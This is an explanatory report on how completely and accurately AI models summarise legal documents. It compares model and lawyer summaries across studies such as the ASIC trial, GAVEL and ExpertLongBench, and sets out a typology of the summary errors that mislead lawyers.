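A year earlier, a trial at the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, had produced the opposite result. interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at* quotes the trial report at length. Amazon Web Services ran the trial for ASIC between 15 January and 16 February 2024, using public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The trial used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

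Ten ASIC staff of varying seniority also summarised the submissions, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The summaries had to cover mentions of ASIC, recommendations, and calls for more regulation, with page references. Language Log describes the prompts given to the staff and the AI as similar, while Johnson (2024), in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI because they understand the task*, describes them as identical.

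Five ASIC employees then marked the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. The summaries written by staff scored 61 points out of 75 and Llama 2's scored 35, as Information Age (2024) reports. When they learned about the model afterwards, three of the assessors said they had suspected it.

*GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) reports scores out of 15 for individual criteria. Llama 2 scored 10 for coherence, close to the staff's 12, but only 5 for reporting what the submissions said about ASIC, where the staff scored 15. Both did badly at identifying recommendations about conflicts of interest, where the staff scored 8 and the model 5. Llama 2 could write a readable summary but often failed to find the material its readers had asked for.

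The assessors' comments, which interest.co.nz reproduces, include examples of both omission and hallucination. The model missed much of what one submission said about ASIC, including a passage under the heading "corporate regulator". Another submission did not mention ASIC. Staff noted this in their summary, but the model supplied analysis that was not in the document. The model also presented recommendations from an attachment as the submission's own, and opened one summary with a minor point about government procurement. One assessor would have gone back to the original submission rather than work from the model's text. The assessors generally agreed that using the model in its current state could create more work, partly because someone would have to check the facts.

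ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the model's summary was bland but not misleading. But the draft report by Amazon Web Services records misleading information in some summaries, as Information Age points out. In a submission to parliament that October, ASIC (2024) said it was not developing the tool further but was still exploring other uses of generative AI.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. The team spent one week improving the prompts and tested only one model. According to the trial report, several promising models came out during the trial, and later ones were expected to do better.

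### Why did the two tests disagree?

The results differ partly because the tests used different models. ASIC tested Llama 2 with a short period of tuning, whereas the companies in the Vals test had built products around newer models. Models have also improved at legal reasoning since then. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that the best accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning questions, rose from about 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026.

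But the human writers were also in very different positions. ASIC's staff, who did well, were summarising submissions about audit and consultancy firms for colleagues, and one of their main jobs was to find comments on their own employer. They had background knowledge that the model lacked, and would have immediately recognised "corporate regulator" as a reference to ASIC. The lawyers in the Vals test, who did badly, were outsiders writing for a client they knew nothing about, so they had hardly more information than the tools.

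The grading also differed. ASIC's assessors read each summary as a whole and could deduct marks for padding, irrelevant material or invented content. The judge in the Vals test gave credit for required facts and ignored everything else. A long summary with some useless or false material could therefore have scored well in the Vals test but would have lost marks in ASIC's.

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) helps to separate these explanations, because it also used Llama 2 and human graders but found the opposite result. In the consumer dispute it used, a customer alleged that a hotel had served her juice with insects in it. Five models and one lawyer each wrote a one-page summary of the complaint and the hotel's response. The models, chosen in April 2024, were Claude 3, GPT-4, Gemini, ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2. The lawyer had a year's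 litigation experience, six hours for each task, and the same prompt as the models. Advanced law students then rated all six summaries for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, without knowing that a person had written one of them.

Students rated Claude 3's summary highest and the lawyer's slightly below every model's. They rated even Llama 2's above the lawyer's, although they noticed that it had invented evidence of a grievance registered on the hotel's website. They said the lawyer's summary captured the gist of both sides' facts but was too brief and left out essential evidence and legal provisions. When the students guessed who had written each summary, 61% thought Claude 3's was by a human, compared with 27% for the lawyer's.

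The study covers only one lawyer and one dispute, so it can't establish how lawyers in general compare with these models. Hemrajani also suggests that the ratings may be unfair to this lawyer, because the lawyer may have realised that the exercise was not a real case and written less, and because the students may have come to expect more detail after reading the models' longer answers. Still, like the Supreme Court study, the result shows that human graders don't automatically prefer human summaries.

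The raters' purpose may matter more than whether they are human. ASIC's assessors worked for the organisation that would have used the summaries, and they considered whether the text would save them any effort. The students were marking an exercise, so a thorough page was little burden to them and could look impressive. None of these studies varied the model, the writers' background knowledge and the grading separately, so they can't show how much each contributed. But together they suggest that a model is most likely to beat a lawyer when the lawyer has no inside knowledge of the matter and the grader rewards coverage.

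### Newer tests against lawyers

In October 2025 Vals AI published another comparison with lawyers, this time on legal research (*VLAIR*, 2025). The company put 200 questions about US law to lawyers, ChatGPT and three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Research differs from summarising because the respondent has to find the sources first. The scoring was stricter, however, and usefully penalised false additions. Half of the total score depended on accuracy, which required an answer to be correct and to have "no incorrect elements".

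The AI products still scored higher than the lawyers. Legal Cheek (2025) reports that they averaged 80% on accuracy, against 71% for the lawyers, and scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69%. This makes it less likely that the tools' lead in the first Vals report came entirely from unpenalised errors, although it can't settle that question for summaries. In Hemrajani's earlier study, by contrast, the students rated the lawyer best at finding precedents, because every case the models offered was either invented or irrelevant to the facts.

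The research comparison shared a weakness with the earlier report, in that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, 2025). Critics also faulted the study for omitting some of the most widely used legal products, including Harvey and CoCounsel (Fortune, 2025).

In comparisons on contracts, the results have been closer or the studies smaller. In a 2025 study of drafting, the best AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced reliable work on 73.3% of the 30 tasks and the best lawyer on 70%, a difference of one task (LawSites, 2025). In an April 2026 test, a senior lawyer from a large US firm, Claude Opus 4.6 and a legal AI tool called Ivo each reviewed 19 commercial contracts. Three experienced attorneys scored the anonymised results, and Ivo beat Claude, according to BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown*. The design is good because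 the participants reviewed the same documents and experts graded the results, but one lawyer is too few to judge how well lawyers perform in general.

The most lopsided result came from a Stanford study of contract law questions, published in June 2026 and described in Leodex's *Stanford Study*. AI answers won about 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons with answers by 16 law professors. Reviewers flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors'. The harm ratings are more informative for summarising, because a general preference can reflect style or length, while a reviewer who flags harm has to find something wrong with the content. However, the questions tested reasoning about contract law, so the study did not measure how faithfully a model reports the contents of a long document.

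### Partial credit and complete answers

Some newer tests count an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement. Zhang and colleagues report that the best system on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of long, multi-step legal tasks, fully passed about 25% of tasks in October 2026, up from about 7% in May. A separate evaluation in June found that the best model met about 83% of the individual criteria. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which publishes its own legal benchmarks, but these figures come from other evaluators.

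Grading is similarly strict in legal research. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 open-ended questions about US law, written by experts. The researchers graded the answers with an LLM judge, which they checked against attorneys. The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly. Zhang and colleagues report a later best result of 55% on this benchmark.

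The gap between 83% of criteria and 25% of tasks is mostly arithmetic, and the same arithmetic applies to summaries. In the Vals test, each summary had about ten required facts, and CoCounsel included 77.2% of them overall. If its omissions had fallen at random, the chance that any one summary contained all ten would have been 0.772^10, or about 7.5%. Real omissions tend to cluster in the harder documents, so the true share of complete summaries was probably higher. The same calculation for the lawyers, who included 50.3%, gives a chance of about one in a thousand. A tool that scores in the seventies can therefore beat the lawyers comfortably even if most of its summaries omit at least one fact that the firm considered essential.

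## How complete are AI summaries of a whole case file?

In the most detailed recent test of summarising whole case files, the best model's summaries contained a little over half of the facts in an expert's history of the same lawsuit. This task is much bigger than summarising a single contract or transcript, because a case file can contain dozens of documents that opposing sides wrote over several years, and a fact the reader needs may appear in only one of them.

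### The first attempt, in 2022

Shen and colleagues released 9,280 summaries from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse as a test for AI models. The summaries cover about 4,500 lawsuits, with an average of more than 75,000 words of documents per case. The Clearinghouse's writers had already selected those documents, usually eight or nine per case, from a much longer court record, so a model that had to start from the full record would have a harder job.

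The models of the time were small summarisation programs, which the researchers trained on the Clearinghouse's own work. One of them, BART, could take in only 1,024 tokens, roughly 1% of a typical file. Its drafts often contained made-up basic facts, such as the filing date or the court's name, and the Clearinghouse's experts said that correcting a draft would take longer than writing a summary from scratch. The researchers then made the task easier by having a writer select the relevant passages, so that the model only had to turn them into paragraphs. Two writers used this system on 40 new cases and gave its text an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 (unusable) to 3 (no edits needed). This took them 180 hours, or 4.5 hours per case, which is longer than an expert usually needs without a model.

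The drafts were also too short, and the writers lengthened them by 65% on average. Omissions were therefore a problem well before the current generation of models.

The Clearinghouse has since tried again with newer technology. *Opening Doors with AI* (Whiston, 2025) describes a six-month project in which the Clearinghouse and the non-profit Free Law Project tested AI for summarising single filings and entire cases. Whiston calls the prototypes practical but gives no accuracy figures.

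### Twelve models and 100 lawsuits

The best figures come from GAVEL, which Dou and colleagues first posted in January 2026. They gave 12 models the documents from 100 Clearinghouse lawsuits and compared the models' summaries with the experts'. Of these lawsuits, 83 began in 2025, so the models are less likely to have been trained on the experts' summaries of them. The files came in five lengths, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The prompt defined all 26 checklist items that the summary had to cover.

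All 12 models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them. The table gives their checklist scores out of 100, averaged over cases. The last two columns show recall for the shortest and longest files.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | F1 | Precision | Recall | Recall, 32,000 tokens | Recall, 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 59.1 | 66.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
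| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 million | 56.9 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200,000 | 55.3 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 53.8 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 39.8 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 128,000 | 52.8 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 131,000 | 51.8 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 34.1 |
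| Qwen3 14B | 131,000 | 50.4 | 66.1 | 43.4 | 53.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 262,000 | 49.0 | 69.3 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Gemma3 12B | 128,000 | 46.4 | 65.9 | 38.0 | 46.4 | 25.7 |
| Gemma3 27B | 128,000 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 37.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 |

For ten of the 12 models, precision was about 10 points or more above recall. For the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, recall was slightly higher. Dou and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to omit key information than to hallucinate. For every 100 values in an expert's summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched about 55, missed about 45 and added about 28 that the expert's summary did not contain, so its omissions would outnumber its hallucinations even if all 28 were false. By the same calculation, GPT-5 missed about 42 and added about 48, so its scores don't show whether omissions or hallucinations were more common.

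Many of the added values were probably true. Dou and colleagues give an example from a lawsuit by a Palestinian woman whom immigration officers were holding in Texas. The expert's summary stops at 1 July 2025, when the district judge had not yet decided whether to accept a recommendation to release her. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary also reports that the judge sent the matter back to the magistrate judge on 16 July. A reader would want to know this, but it lowers Gemini's precision because the expert's summary doesn't include it.

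Gemini's summary also omits details that the expert's includes, although the two are almost the same length (498 and 496 words). Both say that the magistrate judge recommended release, but only the expert's gives the reasons, including that the woman was likely to win and that further detention would do her irreparable harm. The expert also names the President and the Secretary of State, whose public statements the woman cited as evidence that officials were punishing her for her views. Gemini mentions only "a new administration policy". Dou and colleagues noticed that many models tended to leave out the names of particular people and organisations.

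### Which facts do the models miss?

Dou and colleagues also scored each checklist item separately, from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for the filing date, 0.83 for whether the case was a class action and 0.80 for the judge's name. No other item reached 0.7, and the median was 0.43. Its three lowest scores, 0.12, 0.11 and 0, were all for settlement details.

A filing date is easy to find because there is only one, and the complaint that opens the case normally shows it. The judge's name is almost as easy, but some cases have more than one judge. In the Texas case, the expert named only the district judge, while Gemini also named the magistrate judge.

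Items with several values were harder. The five best models scored only about 0.4 to 0.5 for court rulings, the terms of court orders, and the facts behind the claims. To report the rulings well, a model has to find them in documents from different stages of the case and then decide which ones matter. That decision is a matter of judgement, and a lawyer might also leave out an order extending a deadline by three days, so part of the gap may be reasonable disagreement with the expert.

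The same five models scored below 0.2 for related cases, settlements and court-supervised monitoring. These facts are rare. Many of the lawsuits were still in progress, so settlement terms applied in only eight of the 100 cases and monitoring in 15. When such facts do occur, they usually appear only a few times, near the end of the file, whereas the parties' names recur throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro could fit the whole file in its context window, so missing documents can't explain its low settlement scores.

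Eight cases are too few to show how often models miss settlements, and the scoring may exaggerate the problem. The checklist counts an agreement as a settlement only if the court has not entered it as an order. The terms of an agreement entered as an order belong under a different item. If the LLM judge put the same terms under one item for the expert's summary and the other for the model's, the model would lose credit for something it had reported. Lawyers sometimes use these histories to find settlements they can copy, and the result should still worry anyone who does so.

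### Why are summaries of longer cases less complete?

Every model's recall was lower on the longest files than on the shortest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 63.6 to 47.9 and Gemma3 27B's from 50.2 to 24.1. At least two other things changed with the length of the file, so the lower recall may not mean that models lose track of what they read.

Many of the models could not take in the longest files, so they worked from versions that had been cut to fit. A file of 512,000 tokens is more than twice the size of Claude Sonnet 4's context window and four times the size of Gemma3's. From the shortest files to the longest, recall fell by 20 to 26 points for the eight models with windows of 262,000 tokens or less, and by 14 to 18 points for the three with windows of a million tokens. Cutting the documents probably explains some of that difference, although the models with small windows were mostly weaker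 to begin with.

The other is the length of the summaries themselves. The experts wrote more when the case was longer, averaging 470 words for the shortest files and 1,339 for the longest. The models' summaries hardly got longer. For files of 256,000 tokens or more, where the experts averaged about 1,200 words, the commercial models other than GPT-5 typically wrote between 500 and 800, and the open models wrote even less.

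A rough calculation suggests that brevity could account for most of what Gemini 2.5 Pro missed in the longest files, but not for what it missed in the shortest. On the longest files, it wrote 560 words, or 42% of the expert's length. With the expert's density of facts, a summary of that length could have had a recall of at most about 42, and Gemini's was 47.9. On the shortest files, it wrote 86% of the expert's length but had a recall of only 63.6.

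The prompt encouraged this brevity. It asked for a summary that readers could use without consulting the documents, but "without being excessively long or overly detailed", and then repeated the advice to be concise. No version of the prompt in the test asked for 1,200 words, so nobody knows how much that would have improved recall.

Longer summaries would solve only part of the problem, though. On the longest files, GPT-4.1 wrote 767 words and had a recall of 39.8, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only 536 and had a recall of 50.7. GPT-4.1 included less of what the expert had chosen, even though its context window was the same size.

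GPT-5's F1 rose from 52.6 on the shortest files to 55.4 on the longest instead of declining, because its precision rose from 46.8 to 63.1 while its recall fell from 62.6 to 50.7. GPT-5 wrote nearly 1,000 words about even the simplest cases, including statements that no trial, appeal or settlement had taken place. Much of that had no counterpart in a 470-word expert summary. On the longest files, GPT-5 wrote 840 words and the expert wrote 1,339, so more of its material matched the expert's. Its steady F1 therefore reflects the changing length of the experts' summaries as well as its ability to handle long files.

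### Do models lose track of long inputs?

Some of the loss is probably real. When models went through the same files in short pieces and filled in the checklist as they read, they recovered much of the missing information, so it was in the documents and models could recognise it. But a checklist has no word limit, so this result doesn't show whether the original summaries missed those facts because the files were long or because the summaries were short.

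Experiments outside law have isolated the effect of input length more clearly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short mathematics, coding and general-knowledge problems. They separately asked the models to repeat the facts word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B repeated the facts perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy fell even when they inserted only blank spaces.

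This result matters for summaries because a model might be able to quote a settlement clause on request and still fail to take account of it when writing about the case. The size of the effect varied widely. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 on one of them. All of these models are now old.

Newer models seem better at finding facts in long inputs, though the evidence comes from different tests and is only suggestive. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025), most models' accuracy at looking up stored values fell rapidly once the input passed a few tens of thousands of tokens. In *LEAPS* (October 2026), recall stayed fairly steady from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but state tracking declined steadily. State tracking means following a series of changes to work out how things stand at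 the end, and one missed step can make the final answer wrong.

Such changes are common in lawsuits. Dou and colleagues include a federal case about Idaho's abortion law in which a district court ordered the state not to enforce the law in certain medical emergencies. An appeal court suspended that order in September 2023 and lifted the suspension in October. The Supreme Court suspended the order again in January 2024 and restored it in June. The order ended in March 2025, when the parties agreed to dismiss the case. A summary that omitted only the dismissal would contain no false dates, but readers would think the order was still in force.

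A larger context window may not be the solution. *You don't need long context* (November 2026) reported that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of tasks when they repeatedly condensed what they had read and continued from the shorter version. If this also holds for case files, the size of the window matters less than it did for the models in GAVEL. However, condensing is itself a form of summarising, and it could drop a detail that looks unimportant in an early filing but later decides the case.

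### Why did an earlier test give much lower scores?

In *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 Clearinghouse cases, with files averaging about 114,000 tokens. GAVEL's 26 checklist items are adapted from the ones they used. GPT-4o-mini had the best F1, at 16.5, compared with 13.2 for the larger GPT-4o and 11.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Scores rose from 16.5 in *ExpertLongBench* to 59.1 in GAVEL mainly because *ExpertLongBench* gives no partial credit within an item, so the jump does not mean that models became more than three times as complete. Suppose the expert reports four court rulings and the model reports three of them. The model's recall for that item is 0.75 in GAVEL but 0 in *ExpertLongBench*, because one ruling is missing. If the model also mentions a ruling that the expert left out, *ExpertLongBench* gives it 0 for precision too. *ExpertLongBench*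 also chose difficult cases, taking into account document length and the number of appeals, and tested older models.

This scoring makes one of the paper's conclusions hard to assess. Across its 11 tasks, which range from law to chemistry, the models produced something for more than 67% of the required items but still had low F1 scores. Ruan and colleagues warn that such answers can look complete while containing incorrect information. That danger is real, but a score of 0 can mean that the answer was wrong, was incomplete, or included a true detail the expert had omitted.

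Models scored even lower on a related legal task, writing a statement of facts from hearing transcripts and similar records. The records averaged about 187,000 tokens, and the expert-written statements about 5,000. The best F1 score was 7.9.

### How well would a second expert do?

None of these tests had a second expert summarise the same files, so there is no human score to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1. The best substitute is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which directly compared human summaries of other material with those of newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used five document collections, one of them European Union legislation. Three crowd workers ranked each human summary against five machine summaries without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary above any given model's between 66%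 and 90% of the time.

On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher for coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to the source. In GAVEL, the models missed facts while writing less than the experts on long cases. Since the models in this comparison were less informative despite writing more, poor selection of content must be part of the problem, even in models from 2026.

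The crowd workers were not lawyers, and these figures average over material as different as scientific papers and legislation. They also conflict with the Supreme Court study and the Indian consumer case, in which law students preferred machine summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because people asked for an overall preference favour fluent writing. That can't be the whole explanation, since their own crowd workers also preferred the human summaries overall. The quality of the human writing probably matters too, since the lawyer in the Indian study wrote so briefly.

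### Are the newest models more complete?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run GAVEL, *ExpertLongBench* or Multi-LexSum on GPT-5.5, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. This is a serious gap because models have improved a great deal since those tested in GAVEL were released. Repeating the test need not be very expensive, as Dou and colleagues spent $1,800 on commercial models for their entire project.

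The closest evidence comes from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model uses tools to read and search a folder of files. Harvey says its rubrics specify, among other things, the facts, conclusions and citations that a passing answer must include. In Harvey's initial results, GPT-5.5 fully passed 2.1% of tasks.

A revised version, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), reports results from 19 November on 120 unpublished tasks. Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3% of the individual criteria and every criterion on 27.1% of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met every criterion on 16.3% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 9.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 on 5.0%. The 96.3% can't be compared directly with recall in GAVEL, where every model scored far lower, because the HLAB tasks include drafting and editing as well as reading. The grader also has a rubric listing exactly what to look for, whereas GAVEL compares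 a summary with everything an expert chose to write.

Scores are lower when the work depends more on reasoning. On micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.5%. In the original round of tests, no model met every criterion on any matter. Neither benchmark measures how much of a lawsuit's history a model leaves out, so the best available figures on that are still those for 2025 models.

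## Which errors in a summary do the most harm in legal work?

How much harm an error does depends on what the reader does next, as the example below shows. The judgment and the earlier case it cites, *Pike v Rowe*, are both invented.

> Dunne owed Harlow Ltd £4,200 in rent. Under clause 9 of her lease, the landlord may end it for unpaid rent, provided it first gives 30 days' written notice. Harlow gave 12 days' notice, by email. Harlow submits that Dunne had abandoned the flat, but called no evidence of this. Email counts as writing (*Pike v Rowe*), but the notice was too short, so the lease continues. Judge Orr, dissenting, would hold that a tenant in arrears cannot complain of short notice.

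Each sentence in the middle column of the table is a faulty summary of this judgment.

| Error | Faulty summary | What a lawyer relying on it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The landlord may end the lease for unpaid rent. | Tell another landlord to end a lease at once, and lose as Harlow did |
| "May" turned into "must" | After 30 days' written notice, the landlord must end the lease if rent is unpaid. | Tell a tenant that there is no point in asking for more time |
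| Argument reported as a finding | Dunne owed rent and had abandoned the flat. | Advise Harlow that it can safely change the locks |
| Dissent reported as the holding | A tenant in arrears cannot complain of short notice. | Advise a tenant not to contest a 12-day notice |
| Wrong amount | Dunne owed Harlow £2,400 in rent. | Settle Harlow's claim for £1,800 too little |
| Precedent cited for the wrong point | Following *Pike v Rowe*, the court held that 12 days' notice was too short. | Cite *Pike* in court on the length of notice, which it did not concern |
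| Holding stated too broadly | Landlords must give 30 days' notice to end a lease. | Make a landlord wait 30 days under a lease that requires only 14 |
| Overturned decision | Harlow's notice was too short, so the lease continues. (A higher court has since reversed this.) | Build a case on a decision that no longer stands |

Most of these errors are hallucinations, because the judgment does not support them. The dropped condition is an omission. The summary of the overturned decision is neither, since it matches its source exactly.

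None of the sentences looks wrong, and the one that drops the condition and the one taken from the dissent repeat the judgment almost word for word. The remark about email could also mislead. Harlow's notice was too short however it arrived, so the remark was arguably *obiter*, and a lawyer who took it for the holding would be relying on weaker authority than they thought.

People would also discover the mistakes at different times. Someone will probably notice a wrong amount when they check the rent account. But a landlord's lawyer who never learned of the notice condition may first hear of it from the tenant's lawyer in court, after months of wasted costs.

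### Wrong names, dates and amounts

Wrong names and numbers are the easiest errors to count, because a program can check whether each one appears in the source. *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2023) ran this check on summaries of 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments. In summaries by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 86% to 92% of the names and 95% to 96% of the numbers also appeared in the judgment, depending on the prompt. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2024) added GPT-4 Turbo and 100 UK Supreme Court judgments. GPT-4 Turbo's figures were about 91% to 96% for names and 96% to 99% for numbers.

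These percentages are only a rough guide to accuracy. The software sometimes fails to recognise a name, especially in Indian documents, so an unmatched name may be correct. A matched name can also be wrong. In a contempt of court case, ChatGPT listed four lawyers for the appellants as the appellants themselves and reported that they had been found guilty. The check would have passed their names because they were in the judgment.

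In a UK case, OpenAI's Davinci model wrongly reported that an agency was trying to recover £4.5 million from a woman. The judgment mentioned US$2.5 million and, separately, clause 4.5 of a settlement deed, and Deroy and colleagues think the model confused the two. ChatGPT made a similar error in an Indian case, giving a sum as 26,500 rupees instead of 29,500. LegLED, a small summarisation program trained on US documents, made much cruder errors, such as attributing Indian judgments to a federal court in New York.

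The researchers read summaries themselves and found errors in almost all of them. However, they focused on sentences that the automatic checks had marked as doubtful, so this is not an error rate for ordinary summaries. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the models of late 2026.

### Lost conditions and confused speakers

The 2023 study also includes an example of a lost exception. An Indian judgment explained that the buyer ordinarily has to obtain the export licence in a certain type of export contract, but that in one special case the duty had fallen on the sellers. The summary by LegPegasus, another small program, placed the duty on the buyer in one sentence and on the sellers in the next. The contradiction would at least alert a reader. If the summary had included only the second sentence, an exporter's lawyer could have mistaken the exception for the rule.

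Newer systems also omit conditions. In the Vals test, several tools left out the $5,000 reporting threshold. But researchers generally count all omissions together, so there is no separate omission rate for conditions, exceptions and deadlines.

There appear to be no published counts for four of the errors in the table: turning "may" into "must", reporting an argument as a finding, reporting a dissent or passing remark as the holding, and stating a holding too broadly. This gap is serious because each error can reverse a lawyer's advice while leaving every name and number correct. Counting them would take a lot of expert time but seems feasible. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students sorted the errors in 480 model outputs on Vietnamese legal texts into nine types. Two students worked on each output separately, and their agreement was substantial (kappa = 0.72).

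The evidence on this question so far consists only of examples. In *TriBench-Ko*, models read a judgment and decide whether a ready-made statement about it is correct. In one judgment, the Korean Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the mental capacity to make decisions, and rejected the appeal court's reasoning. The Korean model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Court had upheld that reasoning. GPT-4o accepted one containing the argument that it would be more balanced to treat the contract as voidable, meaning valid until someone cancels it. A reader would probably take this for the Court's view, although the Court had held the contract void.

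In an example from Woo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B went beyond its source by writing a heading about "misstatement liability" for a Supreme Court brief section that did not address the subject. The example comes from headings that an LLM judge had already rated poorly, so it does not show how often this happens.

### When a real case does not support the point

A lawyer who confirms that a cited case exists may stop checking there. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a mistake, and that the test of a legal AI system should be whether its claims have "legal warrant". A claim has warrant if the cited authority meets five conditions:

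- it exists
- it supports the claim
- it applies to the situation, including the right jurisdiction and type of party
- it is current on the relevant date
- it has the status the system gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not appear as binding law.

In the main example, a person who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day limit, but the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read the answer on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open. Checking that the cited rule exists, is relevant and contains the 30-day figure would not reveal the error.

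The paper describes the problem convincingly but gives no evidence of how common it is. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all six prompts and 18 answers in the pilot test to show that the labels could be applied.

The five conditions work fairly well for summaries. A summary usually has one known source, so the source's existence is not in doubt. The condition that the source supports the claim covers the wrong amount, the misused precedent, "must" for "may", the overbroad holding and the dropped condition. The paper would label the last two "partial support", because the judgment supports only a narrower statement. The condition on status covers the dissent and the party's argument, and the condition on currency covers the overturned decision.

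A model can check support and status from the judgment alone, but it needs later cases to check whether the decision is current and details of the reader's situation to check whether it applies. It would therefore be unfair to fault a summary of Harlow's case for not fitting another tenant's lease, as long as the summary made clear that the holding depended on clause 9.

The framework is much worse at catching omissions. A summary of the judgment that never mentioned notice would contain no claim about notice to test, so it could have perfect warrant and still be useless to a landlord.

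A summary that people read instead of the source needs the same checking as advice on deadlines or litigation strategy. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest that summaries may need less detailed checking than such advice, which is reasonable if the summary only helps someone decide whether to open the judgment. But their own rule is to check any statement whose truth could plausibly change what a user does, and that includes the 30 days in clause 9.

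There is some evidence on how often real cases are cited for the wrong point, but it comes from court filings, not summaries. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. The problem was already present in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case of invented citations, for which the database *AI Hallucination Cases* records seven misrepresented cases and ten fabricated ones. These figures can't give an error rate because they include only filings in which someone noticed the problem. Misrepresented cases are probably undercounted too, since finding one means reading the case, while a search is often enough to expose an invented one.

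Demir tested six language models on 5,314 excerpts from US judgments, each citing an earlier case and stating its holding in brackets. The models had to pick the hidden holding from a list. In 1,670 excerpts, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none". The models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and the much older GPT-4o-mini did worst, with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna in between. These are mostly small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models might do better.

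The models were given only the excerpt, not the cited case. Similarly, a model summarising a judgment is often given the judgment but not the dozens of earlier cases cited in it. If the model goes beyond the judge's words to explain what one of those cases decided, it has to guess from the context.

Specialist products can have the same problem. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. Their answers might describe a split among the courts and cite a case for it, but the case would not contain what the tool claimed. Other participants said misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

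### Decisions that a later court has overturned

A summary can present an overturned decision as good law in two ways. The model may summarise the old decision without access to the later one, in which case even a careful reading of the old decision would not reveal the problem. Or it may have the later decision and fail to report that it overturned the earlier one.

The first problem is common enough to matter. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites research finding that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed on appeal. If a service never updated its summaries of those decisions, roughly one in thirteen would eventually be out of date, not counting precedents that courts abandon decades later.

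*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested the second problem by giving five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier decisions, in 236 pairs of cases. When asked to name the overruled case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. When asked to confirm that the opinion had overruled a named case, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%, mostly because Gemini answered "unknown". In 55 of the pairs, GPT-5 wrongly answered that the opinion had not overruled the case.

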